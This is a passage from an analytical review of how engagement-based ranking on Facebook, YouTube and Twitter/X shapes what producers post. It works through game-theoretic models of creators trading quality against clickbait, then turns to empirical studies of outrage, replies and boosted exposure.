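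Broader studies suggest that the Polish party's move to 80% negative posts was unusual. *Patterns of Negative Campaigning in Europe* examined Facebook posts by parties in 12 countries during the 2019 European election campaign. Negative posts were less common than positive or neutral ones, but people shared them more. Macdonald, Russell and Hua (2022) also found in *Negative Sentiment and Congressional Cue-Taking on Social Media* that negative posts by candidates for the United States Congress attracted more engagement. The parties were therefore probably right that negative posts increased engagement, but most did not rely on them as heavily as the Polish party did.

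Even the reward for outrage is doubtful for news organisations. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) covers about 6.1 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries, including Poland and Spain. Negative posts were less common than others and got less engagement. However, the posts date from January 2020 to April 2024, and Facebook changed the weights on reactions in 2020. Negative news also includes obituaries and reports of floods, so it is a much wider category than outrage bait, which is content made to anger people so that they respond.

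*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) compares Facebook with Twitter. From the autumn of 2018, local Republican parties in the United States got far more engagement on Facebook, but not on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022) reports that people shared these parties' Facebook posts 1,684,586 times in the first half of 2019, twice the figure for local Democratic parties, which posted more often.

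The contrast with Twitter makes it less likely that a general surge in Republican enthusiasm explains the rise. But the rise came several months after Facebook announced the formula and coincided with the campaign for the November 2018 elections. Reuning acknowledged that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. The comparison also concerns how people responded to the posts, and the local parties may not have changed what they posted.

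In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected posts from a sample of the pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed. They used earlier trends to predict what these pages and groups would have posted without the 2018 change. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than predicted in the first year and 22.1% higher by the fourth, while the number of political posts barely changed.

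Zaman and colleagues interpret this as Facebook filtering out other content. However, their data cover what pages and groups published, not what reached people's feeds, so it seems more likely that producers published less on other subjects. If politics made up 18% of posts, the average over the whole period, a 15.5% rise would take it to about 20.8%. For that to happen with no change in the number of political posts, non-political posts would have to fall by about 16%. A gardening page that loses reach, for example, may post less. This would make the feed more political without anyone turning to outrage, though elections, the pandemic and Facebook's other changes may also have contributed.

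Producers can also improve their posts when a platform changes what it rewards. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) studied German newspapers after Facebook changes in December 2013 and August 2014 that favoured high-quality news. Using the newspapers' print editions in their analysis, they found that each newspaper's Facebook posts became about half a standard deviation less concentrated on a few political viewpoints.

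Facebook's decision to reduce the weight on comments and shares for political content provides the most direct test of how publishers responded to that weight. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) matched Facebook posts by major American newspapers with the print headlines of the same articles. Since Facebook doesn't rank print headlines, they show roughly how each newspaper would have presented the story without Facebook's ranking. Shen measured political slant by comparing the wording of the posts and headlines with phrases that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress.

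Facebook announced the reduction on 19 July 2022. In the three weeks before, the gap between print and Facebook was about 0.71 points wider for each extra point of slant in the print headline. In the three weeks after, it was about 0.41 points wider, a 43% smaller effect. Average views per post dropped by about a quarter, but readers who saw a post were as likely to respond as before. This suggests that editors were reacting to Facebook rather than to a change in their readers' tastes. The effect was already clear in the first two weeks, so newspapers can adjust much faster than the complaints of 2018 and 2019 suggest.

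The measure of slant is crude, though. It scored the online headline "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" as strongly left-leaning and a print version with "Dismantling the Care Act" as neutral, although "dismantling" sounds more hostile. Shen also found that the gap in emotional tone between the newspapers' posts and their print headlines did not change after the announcement.

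## Game theory of quality and gaming, 2016 to 2026

Evidence from real platforms rarely shows what producers would have made under a different ranking. Game theory allows that comparison for hypothetical producers. A theorist specifies what producers can make, their production costs and how the platform ranks their work, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no producer gains by changing only its own. The theorist also specifies what each item is worth to users, so she can calculate exactly how much value they lose.

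### Strategic classification

The number of books in a family's home predicts how well the children do at school. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine a school that admits children partly based on this number. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads, and the number then predicts much less.

"Strategic Classification" (Hardt et al., 2016) models classification as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant knows the rule and changes his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. Jury wants to make the decision Contestant deserved before he changed anything.

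Jury can often do well by anticipating the response. Suppose that children from homes with more than 100 books deserve a place at a school, and that any family would buy up to 200 books to get one. If the school asks for 100 books, a family with none will buy 100. If it asks for 300, only families that already had more than 100 will buy enough to qualify. The school then admits the right children, but their parents have to buy up to 200 useless books. Similarly, a platform that sets a high bar for clicks may make good producers add clickbait to reach a rank their work already deserved.

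Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding such rules when costs have a simple structure, as they do with books. For costs in general, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their method beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming, although they had to model the spammers' costs and responses themselves.

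This model leaves out two important features of a feed. Producers in a feed compete with each other, whereas Jury can accept any number of contestants. Producers who game a ranking also change what users get, but buying books doesn't change the child whom the school admits.

### Competing for users

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) adds competition between providers. In its first example, provider A can offer one of two items and provider B has only one. The table gives each user's satisfaction with each item, from 0 to 1.

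| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first item | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A's second item | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The platform shows each user the available item that satisfies them most, and each provider wants as many viewers as possible. If A offers its second item, it wins only user 3, and total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. If A offers its first item, it narrowly wins users 2 and 3, and total satisfaction falls to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. A therefore offers its first item, even though users are less satisfied overall.

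This platform ranks by true satisfaction, so it has no proxy problem. Users still lose out because A gets as much for barely beating B as for being far better. Some of the harm that producers do to users would therefore remain even if a platform could measure value perfectly, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain all of it.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz propose to reward each provider for what it adds to a user's satisfaction, using a method called the Shapley value. If two items would satisfy a user at 0.9 and 0.8, the platform shows the better one with probability 0.5, the other with probability 0.4, and nothing with probability 0.1. In the example, A would then expect 0.7 viewers with its first item and 1.6 with its second, so it would offer the second. Expected satisfaction would be about 2.15, which is higher than 2.0 even though an empty slot counts as zero. Platforms are unlikely to leave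 slots empty on purpose, but Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no rule can always show something while also satisfying their fairness conditions and guaranteeing that providers can settle on fixed items.

Later models let producers choose from a continuous range of content. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models producers who choose both a genre and a level of quality. If pleasing everyone at once is cheap, all producers make content in the same genre and compete their profits down to zero. They specialise when the cost of quality rises steeply enough, which reduces competition and can let them make a profit.

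Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) use a similar model in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* to study the algorithm itself. An algorithm that often shows people lower-ranked items encourages broadly appealing content, while one that mostly shows its top choices encourages specialised content. They suggest that platforms calculate the equilibrium before launching a new algorithm, and demonstrate this on film and music data. An ordinary A/B test can miss the effect on producers, because a platform can't neatly divide them into separate groups and they often take time to adapt. Their method assumes that producers know how the system works and fully control how it represents their content, which is at best roughly true of a large YouTube channel with good analytics.

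### A model with gaming tricks

In the models so far, producers win by suiting users better than their rivals do. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add a cheap way to win that makes content worse. Each creator chooses an amount of quality $q$ and an amount of gaming tricks $g$. In the paper's main example:

$$\text{engagement score}=q+g$$

$$\text{cost to the creator}=q+\gamma g$$

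$$\text{utility to the user}=q-\frac{g}{t}+\alpha$$

Quality $q$ and tricks $g$ raise the score equally, but a unit of tricks takes only $\gamma$ units of effort, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Users with a higher tolerance $t$ mind tricks less. Content made with no effort is worth $\alpha$ to a user. On Twitter, $q$ might be fact-checking and $g$ offensive wording, which takes only a few words to add.

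Users consume an item only if its utility to them is at least zero, and the platform recommends the highest-scoring item that meets this threshold. Winning all the users is worth 1 to a creator, who bears the cost of making the content whether or not it wins.

### Two creators, worked through

Suppose there are two creators and one type of user, with $t=\alpha=1$, and tricks take no effort ($\gamma=0$). If neither creator works on quality or uses tricks, both items have $q=g=0$ and a utility of 1, so users get 1 however the platform ranks the items.

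When creators respond to engagement ranking, each can use one unit of tricks with zero quality, because the user's utility is then exactly zero and the user still accepts the item. Each further unit of tricks requires one more unit of quality to keep the user, so $g=q+1$. Winning is worth 1, and no creator will put in more than that, so quality is at most 1.

If either creator always chose the same quality, the other could go slightly higher and win every time, so both vary their quality at random. A creator is willing to choose any level from 0 to 1 only if the chance of winning at each level equals its cost. That happens when the rival is equally likely to choose any level in that range, since a creator who chooses quality 0.7, at a cost of 0.7, then wins 70% of the time.

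The winner has the higher of two such random draws, which averages 2/3. Its tricks average 5/3 and its engagement score averages 7/3, so its average utility to users is $2/3-5/3+1=0$. Users lose all the benefit they had when creators made no effort. The creators gain nothing either, because each puts in an average effort of 1/2 to win half the time.

If the platform could rank by quality, creators would compete in the same way but have no reason to use tricks. The winner's quality would again average 2/3, and users would get $2/3+1=5/3$.

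The result changes if tricks cost half as much as quality ($\gamma=0.5$). A creator who uses $g\le 1$ needs no quality and pays $g/2$. Beyond that, the cost is $(g-1)+g/2$, which reaches 1 at $g=4/3$, when quality is only 1/3. Again the chance of beating the rival must equal the cost, which gives the following averages for the winner:

$$\text{welfare}=\int_0^1(1-g)\,\frac{g}{2}\,dg=\frac{1}{12}$$

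$$\text{quality}=\int_1^{4/3}(g-1)(4.5g-3)\,dg=\frac{5}{36}$$

The factors $g/2$ and $4.5g-3$ are the probability densities of the winner's tricks on each range. The table shows averages for the content users consume in each case.

| Case | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort, any ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Engagement ranking, free tricks | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
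| Engagement ranking, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality ranking | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

An analyst who looked only at engagement would consider the second row a triumph, because engagement has risen from nothing to 2.33.

The example also shows how much harm comes from sorting and how much from changed content. With free tricks, every item in the equilibrium has a utility of zero, so the platform couldn't help users by re-sorting the items. With $\gamma=0.5$, some items still have positive utility. A platform that knew users' true preferences and picked the better of the two items would give them 5/12 on average. So of the total loss of 11/12, the change in content accounts for 7/12 and sorting by engagement for 4/12.

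This supports the claim that a proxy degrades further when producers respond, but the starting point favours the claim. The two original items are identical, so ranking them by engagement can't do any harm. If they had differed, ranking alone might have done some harm. The last row also shows that a response from producers isn't bad in itself, since it raises welfare from 1 to 1.67 when the platform ranks by the right measure.

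### Why good content carries bait

In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, the same items tend to have both quality and clickbait tricks. They prove that if users are alike and tricks take effort or money, an item with more tricks than another always has at least as much quality. This differs from the common view that a feed contains honest, careful work and separate clickbait, which the platform must tell apart.

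Quality and tricks rise together because users put up with tricks only if the content makes up for them. The better a video is, the more lurid a thumbnail its creator can use. MrBeast's advice to pair a striking title with a video that delivers on it fits this pattern. If users differ in how much they tolerate tricks, the pattern holds among items aimed at one type of user, but not necessarily across the whole feed.

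A platform that penalises every item with a teasing headline may therefore remove some of its best content. High quality is also not enough to show that users are well off. In the case with free tricks, the highest-quality item scores 1 for quality but has two units of tricks, and is worth no more to users than the lowest-quality item.

### When users differ

Ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality if all users have the same tolerance, but it can produce less if users differ in tolerance. Immorlica and colleagues prove the second result for a large number of user types whose tolerances are suitably far apart, and their numerical estimates suggest that two types are enough.

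A case with two types of users shows why. Half the users accept almost no tricks ($t$ close to 0), and the other half have a tolerance of 0.5. Tricks are free and $\alpha$ is still 1. In equilibrium, each creator targets the intolerant users half the time and the tolerant users the other half. A quarter of the time, both creators target the tolerant users, and the intolerant users find nothing they are willing to consume. Creators also invest less in quality, because each is mostly competing for half the audience. Average engagement is about 0.41, whereas ranking by quality would produce 0.67, because creators would compete for everyone with content that both groups accept.

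This result suggests that platforms that rank by engagement to make money could earn more by ranking on something else, although a test over a few days would not reveal this if producers take longer to respond. YouTube's finding that watch time rose slightly after it demoted salacious videos is consistent with this, but the model's explanation, that users leave when nothing suits them, is only one possibility.

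Immorlica and colleagues also show that engagement ranking is always worse for users than random choice when there is one type of user and $\alpha$ is positive. In the worked case, random choice gives creators no reason to do anything, so users keep their original payoff of 1. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, both methods give users a payoff of zero. With two types of user, either method can be better for users, depending on how far apart the two types' tolerances are.

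The comparison with random choice is less alarming than it sounds, because it assumes that content made with no effort is worth something to everyone. On a real platform, much of that content would be spam or duplicates, and choosing at random would bring back the problem ranking was meant to solve.

The model may also be too favorable to engagement ranking. Its users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it, and can always refuse it. Clickbait works because people can't judge an item's worth until they have clicked. If users could end up consuming content with negative utility, their welfare could fall below zero. Creators would also need less quality to compensate for gaming, which would weaken the link between quality and gaming.

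### A check on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link in data from an audit of Twitter's ranking, in which 1,730 people answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. They measured tricks by the tweet author's anger, which readers rated from 0 to 4, and quality by the tweet's number of favourites (likes).

| Rank correlation between anger and favourites | All tweets | Political | Not political |
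|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

The correlations are all positive but weak, and only the last is too small to distinguish from chance. Immorlica and colleagues suggest they may be weak because people differ in how they rate anger.

A bigger difficulty is that favourites are a form of engagement. In the model, tricks raise engagement, so angry tweets should get more favourites even if they are no better than calm ones. The positive correlation could arise because quality and tricks go together, or just because anger makes people press the button. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a separate measure of quality, such as expert ratings.

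Subject matter probably accounts for some of the correlation too. In the personalised feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets alone. This could happen if political tweets are both angrier and more popular than others, even if better tweets are no angrier within either group. The data are therefore compatible with the theorem but do little to support it.

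### Does publishing the algorithm help?

The usual case for secrecy is that people can't easily game a rule they don't know. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary but call it an unreliable defence, since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. On YouTube, producers known as reply girls learned how suggestions worked by posting videos and watching the view counts.

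Immorlica and colleagues argue that publishing the algorithm can improve content. In their model, with one type of user, the average quality of what people consume always falls as tricks become more expensive. Creators will spend no more than the value of winning, so money spent on tricks can't go toward quality. In the worked case, quality drops from 2/3 to 5/36 when the cost of tricks rises from 0 to 0.5. A creator who doesn't know the formula has to work it out, so publishing it makes tricks cheaper and leaves more for quality.

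The arithmetic is right, but it's a weak argument for publishing. Users don't benefit from quality that only compensates them for tricks. In the worked case, their welfare under engagement ranking is $\gamma^2/3$, so it rises from 0 when tricks are free to 1/12 at $\gamma=0.5$, and approaches 1/3 as tricks become as expensive as quality. Making tricks less expensive therefore raises the quality of what users consume but leaves them worse off overall. This example gives a platform that cares about its users a reason to make gaming expensive, such as by demoting clickbait.

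The result for quality also depends on users being alike. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with $N$ types of user in which tricks take no effort, yet average quality is at most $1/N$ under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. With ten types, the limit under engagement ranking is 0.1.

The model leaves out other effects of publishing the formula. Knowing it might help honest creators as well as cynical ones, and lets outsiders criticise a bad measure. Kerkhof's study of YouTube showed that creators respond strongly once a rule becomes obvious, and Facebook told publishers in 2018 that comments would count for more. Neither case shows what would have happened to quality if the same rule had stayed hidden.

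A platform could also reveal only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers a decision-maker who announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. If people's prior beliefs about the rule can take any form, finding the best set to announce is NP-hard. Platforms that publish general descriptions but not weights do something similar.

### Ranking that punishes exaggeration

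Instead of hiding its rule, a platform can choose one that makes honesty profitable. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, design such a rule for a platform that starts out knowing nothing about its items. Each item has a fixed value $\mu$ to people who click on it. Its seller chooses how enticing to make the description, which determines the click rate $s$, and wants as many clicks as possible. In the paper's main example, the platform's payoff from recommending an item is:

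$$u=s\mu-\lambda(s-\mu)^2$$

The first term rewards clicks on valuable items, and the second penalises descriptions that don't match the value. With $\lambda=5$, the platform's ideal click rate is 1.1 times the item's value, so it wants slightly flattering descriptions. For an item worth 0.8, the ideal rate is 0.88, which gives the platform a payoff of 0.672. If the seller exaggerates until everybody clicks, the payoff drops to 0.6.

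Finding the best item isn't enough to prevent this. If the platform always recommends the most valuable item, its seller will push the click rate to 1. If the platform takes exaggeration into account and picks the item with the highest payoff, the seller of the best item can still exaggerate until it is barely preferable to the runner-up. The same problem arises in Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's example, where A needed only to beat B.

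The proposed algorithm, UCB-S, therefore adds a threat of permanent removal from recommendations for items whose click rate doesn't match their worth after the click. It keeps a range of plausible values for each of the two, narrows the ranges as data come in, and drops an item once the ranges show a mismatch. An honest seller is very unlikely to be dropped because of bad luck.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $K$ items and $T$ recommendations, the platform's total loss compared with the ideal grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT}$ in every equilibrium. If the number of recommendations quadruples, the total loss about doubles, so the average loss per recommendation falls by about half. Under algorithms that ignore sellers' incentives, the average loss generally doesn't shrink.

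In a simulation, four sellers with items worth between 0.675 and 0.75 adjusted their click rates over 20 rounds of 50,000 recommendations each. All four started at the maximum click rate and stayed near it under a standard algorithm. Under UCB-S, the best seller moved close to the ideal, while the weaker sellers kept exaggerating more because they had less to lose from removal. UCB-S did worse than the standard algorithm at first, because it had removed all the sellers and had to choose among them at random.

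The method resembles the signal Facebook introduced in 2014, which compared clicks with how long people stayed away from the feed. But UCB-S assumes that the platform can measure an item's true worth once someone has clicked. Facebook and YouTube had only proxies, such as reading time and watch time, which producers could raise by padding. The threat of removal also depends on removal being permanent, and a reply girl could return within a day by opening a new channel.

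*Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) extends this approach to creators who misreport the features of their items, for example by adding false tags to their uploads. It relies on the platform dealing with the same creators repeatedly, which gives them a reputation to lose.

### Prizes, fees and exposure

Researchers have more recently modelled how a platform should divide exposure among creators. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026), the best division depends on the platform's aim. To maximise the quality of what users see, the platform should give all the exposure to the best item. To raise the average quality of everything on the site, when each improvement takes more effort than the last, it should divide exposure equally among all creators but the worst. With ten creators, the top nine would each get a ninth. If the platform combines the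 two aims, the best creator may get more than the others, the middle ones get equal shares and the last gets nothing.

In *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025) propose charging creators an entry fee and adding the money to the rewards for good content. They prove that this can raise quality. The fee discourages people who upload large amounts of poor material, and the larger rewards give other creators more to compete for.

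Both proposals assume that the platform can rank by quality. Zhu and colleagues suggest interpreting quality as the probability that a user engages with an item, but substituting engagement for quality causes the original problem. If creators can raise engagement with tricks, a larger prize gives them more reason to do so. The results would apply to a real platform only to the extent that its measure of quality is hard to game.

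Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, show that a platform may recommend unappealing content even when no one is gaming it. Creators work harder if they expect an audience, so an ad-funded platform sometimes shows users content that isn't worth their time to keep creators motivated. Creators below a certain level of ability get no attention, while those just above it get a substantial amount. When advertising becomes more profitable, the platform relies more on paying able creators and less on showing their work to people who don't want it. Poor recommendations may therefore result from the platform's own choices and aren't necessarily evidence of gaming.

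Users' behaviour can matter as much as the platform's. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, 2026) models people who decide whether to search for good content or watch passively, and providers who decide how much effort to make. If people can't tell good content from bad, they stop searching and providers stop making high-quality content. Good and bad content coexist when people can distinguish them well enough and the incentives suit both sides. This adds to the case against clickbait, because misleading titles make it harder for people to tell what is good.

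*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2025) finds that producers who seek engagement each concentrate on a single feature of content. Different producers choose different features, so competition for engagement doesn't have to make all content alike. The YouTube creators Kerkhof studied showed a similar tendency, moving away from mainstream subjects when they added advertisements.

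### How far, but not how fast

An equilibrium describes where producers might end up. In the worked case, welfare falls from 1 to 0, but the calculation doesn't show how long this takes. The creators in that case know the formula, the users' tolerance and each other's costs from the start, and choose their content once. Real producers have to discover these things by experimenting, and may stop long before they reach the equilibrium.

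Hron and colleagues also show that some of their games have no equilibrium in which each producer sticks to one kind of content, so producers who keep reacting to one another may never settle on what to make.

Some researchers therefore simulate the adjustment. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) compares creators who respond to a platform with creators who don't, to test how much the response matters. Because the equilibrium is too hard to calculate in complex cases, its simulated creators make small changes that improve their own results until their behavior stabilizes. *CHASE* (2026) studies how a whole population of content adapts to a ranking repeatedly. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models how publishers learn to get cited by AI systems that answer questions.

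Even these models use rounds as their unit of time. The 20 rounds in Kleine Buening and colleagues' simulation might take a day if sellers tested new descriptions every hour, or more than a year if they revised them once a month. Converting rounds into days would require knowing how often producers change their content and how much they learn each time. American newspapers changed their Facebook posts within two weeks of an announcement in 2022, while the reply girls took months to take over YouTube's suggestions, so no single conversion will fit every kind of producer.

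## Separating the ranker's effect from the producers', 2021 to 2026

A researcher who finds a feed full of angry posts can't tell from the feed alone whether the algorithm promoted them or people wrote more of them. Much of the evidence separating the two effects comes from Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Its users can switch from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow.

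### The same person's two feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected both feeds from 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and kept them hidden, while the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

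Both feeds came from the same moment, so producers could not have adapted to one and not the other. The table shows how far the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological tweets.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

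If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than 68% of the chronological ones. The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards people's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations), and its tweets left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence there against using engagement as a proxy for what people want. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet the ranked feed was barely better than the chronological one at finding tweets that people said they wanted, and worse at finding political tweets that they wanted.

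Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It still contained about as much hostility towards that side as Twitter's feed did. What people say they want is therefore also an imperfect measure of value.

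The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because producers can game it by posting more. An account that posts every ten minutes will often be near the top. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data by account, using equal numbers of left- and right-leaning participants. Six news organisations, including the New York Times and the Associated Press, were among the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feed. None of the six made the top ten in the ranked feed, where political commentators took several places. News organisations post a lot, which may explain some of their lead in the chronological feed.

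The reanalysis also found that accounts that posted more agitating content reached more people in the ranked feed, as did those that Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, replied to or retweeted. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but this difference disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for posting style, Musk's attention and verified status. These are correlations, so they don't prove that an account would have gained readers by posting more agitating content. But producers looking for successful accounts to copy would have seen the same pattern.

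### What people value and what they reply to

Twitter's ranked feed could also include posts from accounts the user did not follow, so part of the difference Milli and colleagues found may come from its larger pool of posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoided this problem in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) by studying which posts the algorithm promoted from accounts people already followed.

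In September and October 2024, researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model then identified the values each post expressed. For each person, the researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to that person and by how much the algorithm promoted them, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

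People followed accounts that shared their values to some extent, with an average correlation of 0.30. From those accounts' posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that fitted people's values less well, with a correlation of −0.15. The figures differed by party:

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
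| The same, in a repeat of the study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of the engagement, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. As a rough illustration, if all the other engagement were likes, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total score at a weight of 27, and over 40% at a weight of ten, the ratio in the code that X published in August 2026.

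The explanation is plausible but rests on only 961 engagements, from 149 people, that the researchers could match to values. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a proper causal test. They also can't tell whether Democrats are more inclined to argue or just see more posts on X that they disagree with.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports a reply to the study from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, that gives the explanation some support. He said the prediction of replies had been the largest reason people saw rage bait. In July 2026, X multiplied this prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which he said cut rage bait by an "order of magnitude", or roughly 90%. He published no data, and as a former executive he has reason to present the change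 as a success. But if the figure is even roughly right, a platform can hide most rage bait by changing one part of its formula.

### What a comparison of feeds leaves out

Milli and colleagues point out that the ranking algorithm may have influenced the chronological feed too. If people have learned to write angrier tweets because they get more attention, those tweets appear in both feeds. The following invented example shows the percentage of angry posts in four feeds.

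| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts people would write without engagement ranking | 10% | 14% |
| Posts people write now | 16% | 30% |

Engagement ranking has added 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%. A researcher who compares today's two feeds finds a difference of only 14 points, because producers added the other six to both feeds.

The comparison also overstates the algorithm's effect by itself. Ranking would have added only four points with the original posts, but it now adds 14 because producers have given it more angry posts to choose from. Producers can therefore have a large effect even when the difference between the feeds is large, and the two effects can't be divided into shares that add up to 100%. Nobody can observe the first row today, because people have been posting under engagement ranking for years.

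The same applies to X's change to replies. If the new formula hid 90% of the rage bait, people wouldn't have seen so much of it without the old one. But we can't tell from this how much of it people wrote because of the old formula.

### Learning to express outrage

Measuring the producers' side requires knowing how people change what they post when their posts get more attention. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied this with 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's disputed nomination to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The others, who were less political on the whole, had tweeted about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

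The researchers trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They tested whether people who got more likes and shares for outrage on one day expressed more of it the next day they tweeted. They controlled for how much each person tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week, and how many likes and shares their other tweets got.

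When feedback for outrage doubled, for example from five likes and shares to ten, the person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. If every doubling had the same effect, ten times the feedback would increase outrage by about 7–10%. The researchers checked that major news events did not explain the result, but a private quarrel lasting two days could still have raised both the first day's likes and the second day's outrage.

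People who had been tweeting for longer responded less to feedback, possibly because they had already learned what worked. If so, the 2–3% understates how much feedback had changed them over the years.

Group norms also mattered. People with more politically extreme contacts expressed more outrage than people with equally extreme views but more moderate contacts, but likes and shares affected them less. They may have learned what to post by reading their feeds, and so had less need to learn from likes. Brady and colleagues also acknowledge that people who enjoy expressing outrage may choose such contacts.

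To test cause and effect, they ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Nine of the tweets expressed outrage for one group, and none did for the other. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

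In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups. People who had seen the neutral feed initially favoured neutral tweets, but their odds of choosing outrage rose by roughly 10% each round. People who had seen the outraged feed initially chose outrage by odds of about five to one. They had less left to learn, and their odds rose by only about 4% a round. In the second experiment, the group with the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post more of them. Likes can therefore teach people to express less outrage as well as more, depending on which tweets are rewarded.

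These experiments show that people can quickly work out what earns likes, but not that they will give up what they want to say to get likes, because the participants had an incentive to collect them and chose between tweets somebody else had written. This made them more like a political party's social media staff than ordinary users.

### More attention, more posts

Brady and colleagues couldn't control how many likes real users received. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak came closer in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (2026), which reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. For about two weeks, Twitter multiplied by 16 the ranking scores of all tweets from a randomly chosen third of these users. The researchers measured all the users' activity over the following two weeks.

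The boosted users received an average of 724 likes, replies and retweets, while the others received 269. But the median was 8 in both groups, so a minority of accounts must have received most of the extra attention. Afterwards, the boosted users spent about six minutes (1%) more on Twitter over two weeks and wrote 0.66 more tweets, on top of an average of about 38.

Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that each extra engagement led the average user to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter. For the most responsive 1% of users, the figure was more than 2.12 minutes, while for over a quarter of users it was negative. The average depends heavily on the method. Dividing the total extra time by the total extra engagements gives a much smaller number:

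$$\frac{5.976 \text{ minutes}}{455.6 \text{ engagements}}\approx 0.8 \text{ seconds per engagement}$$

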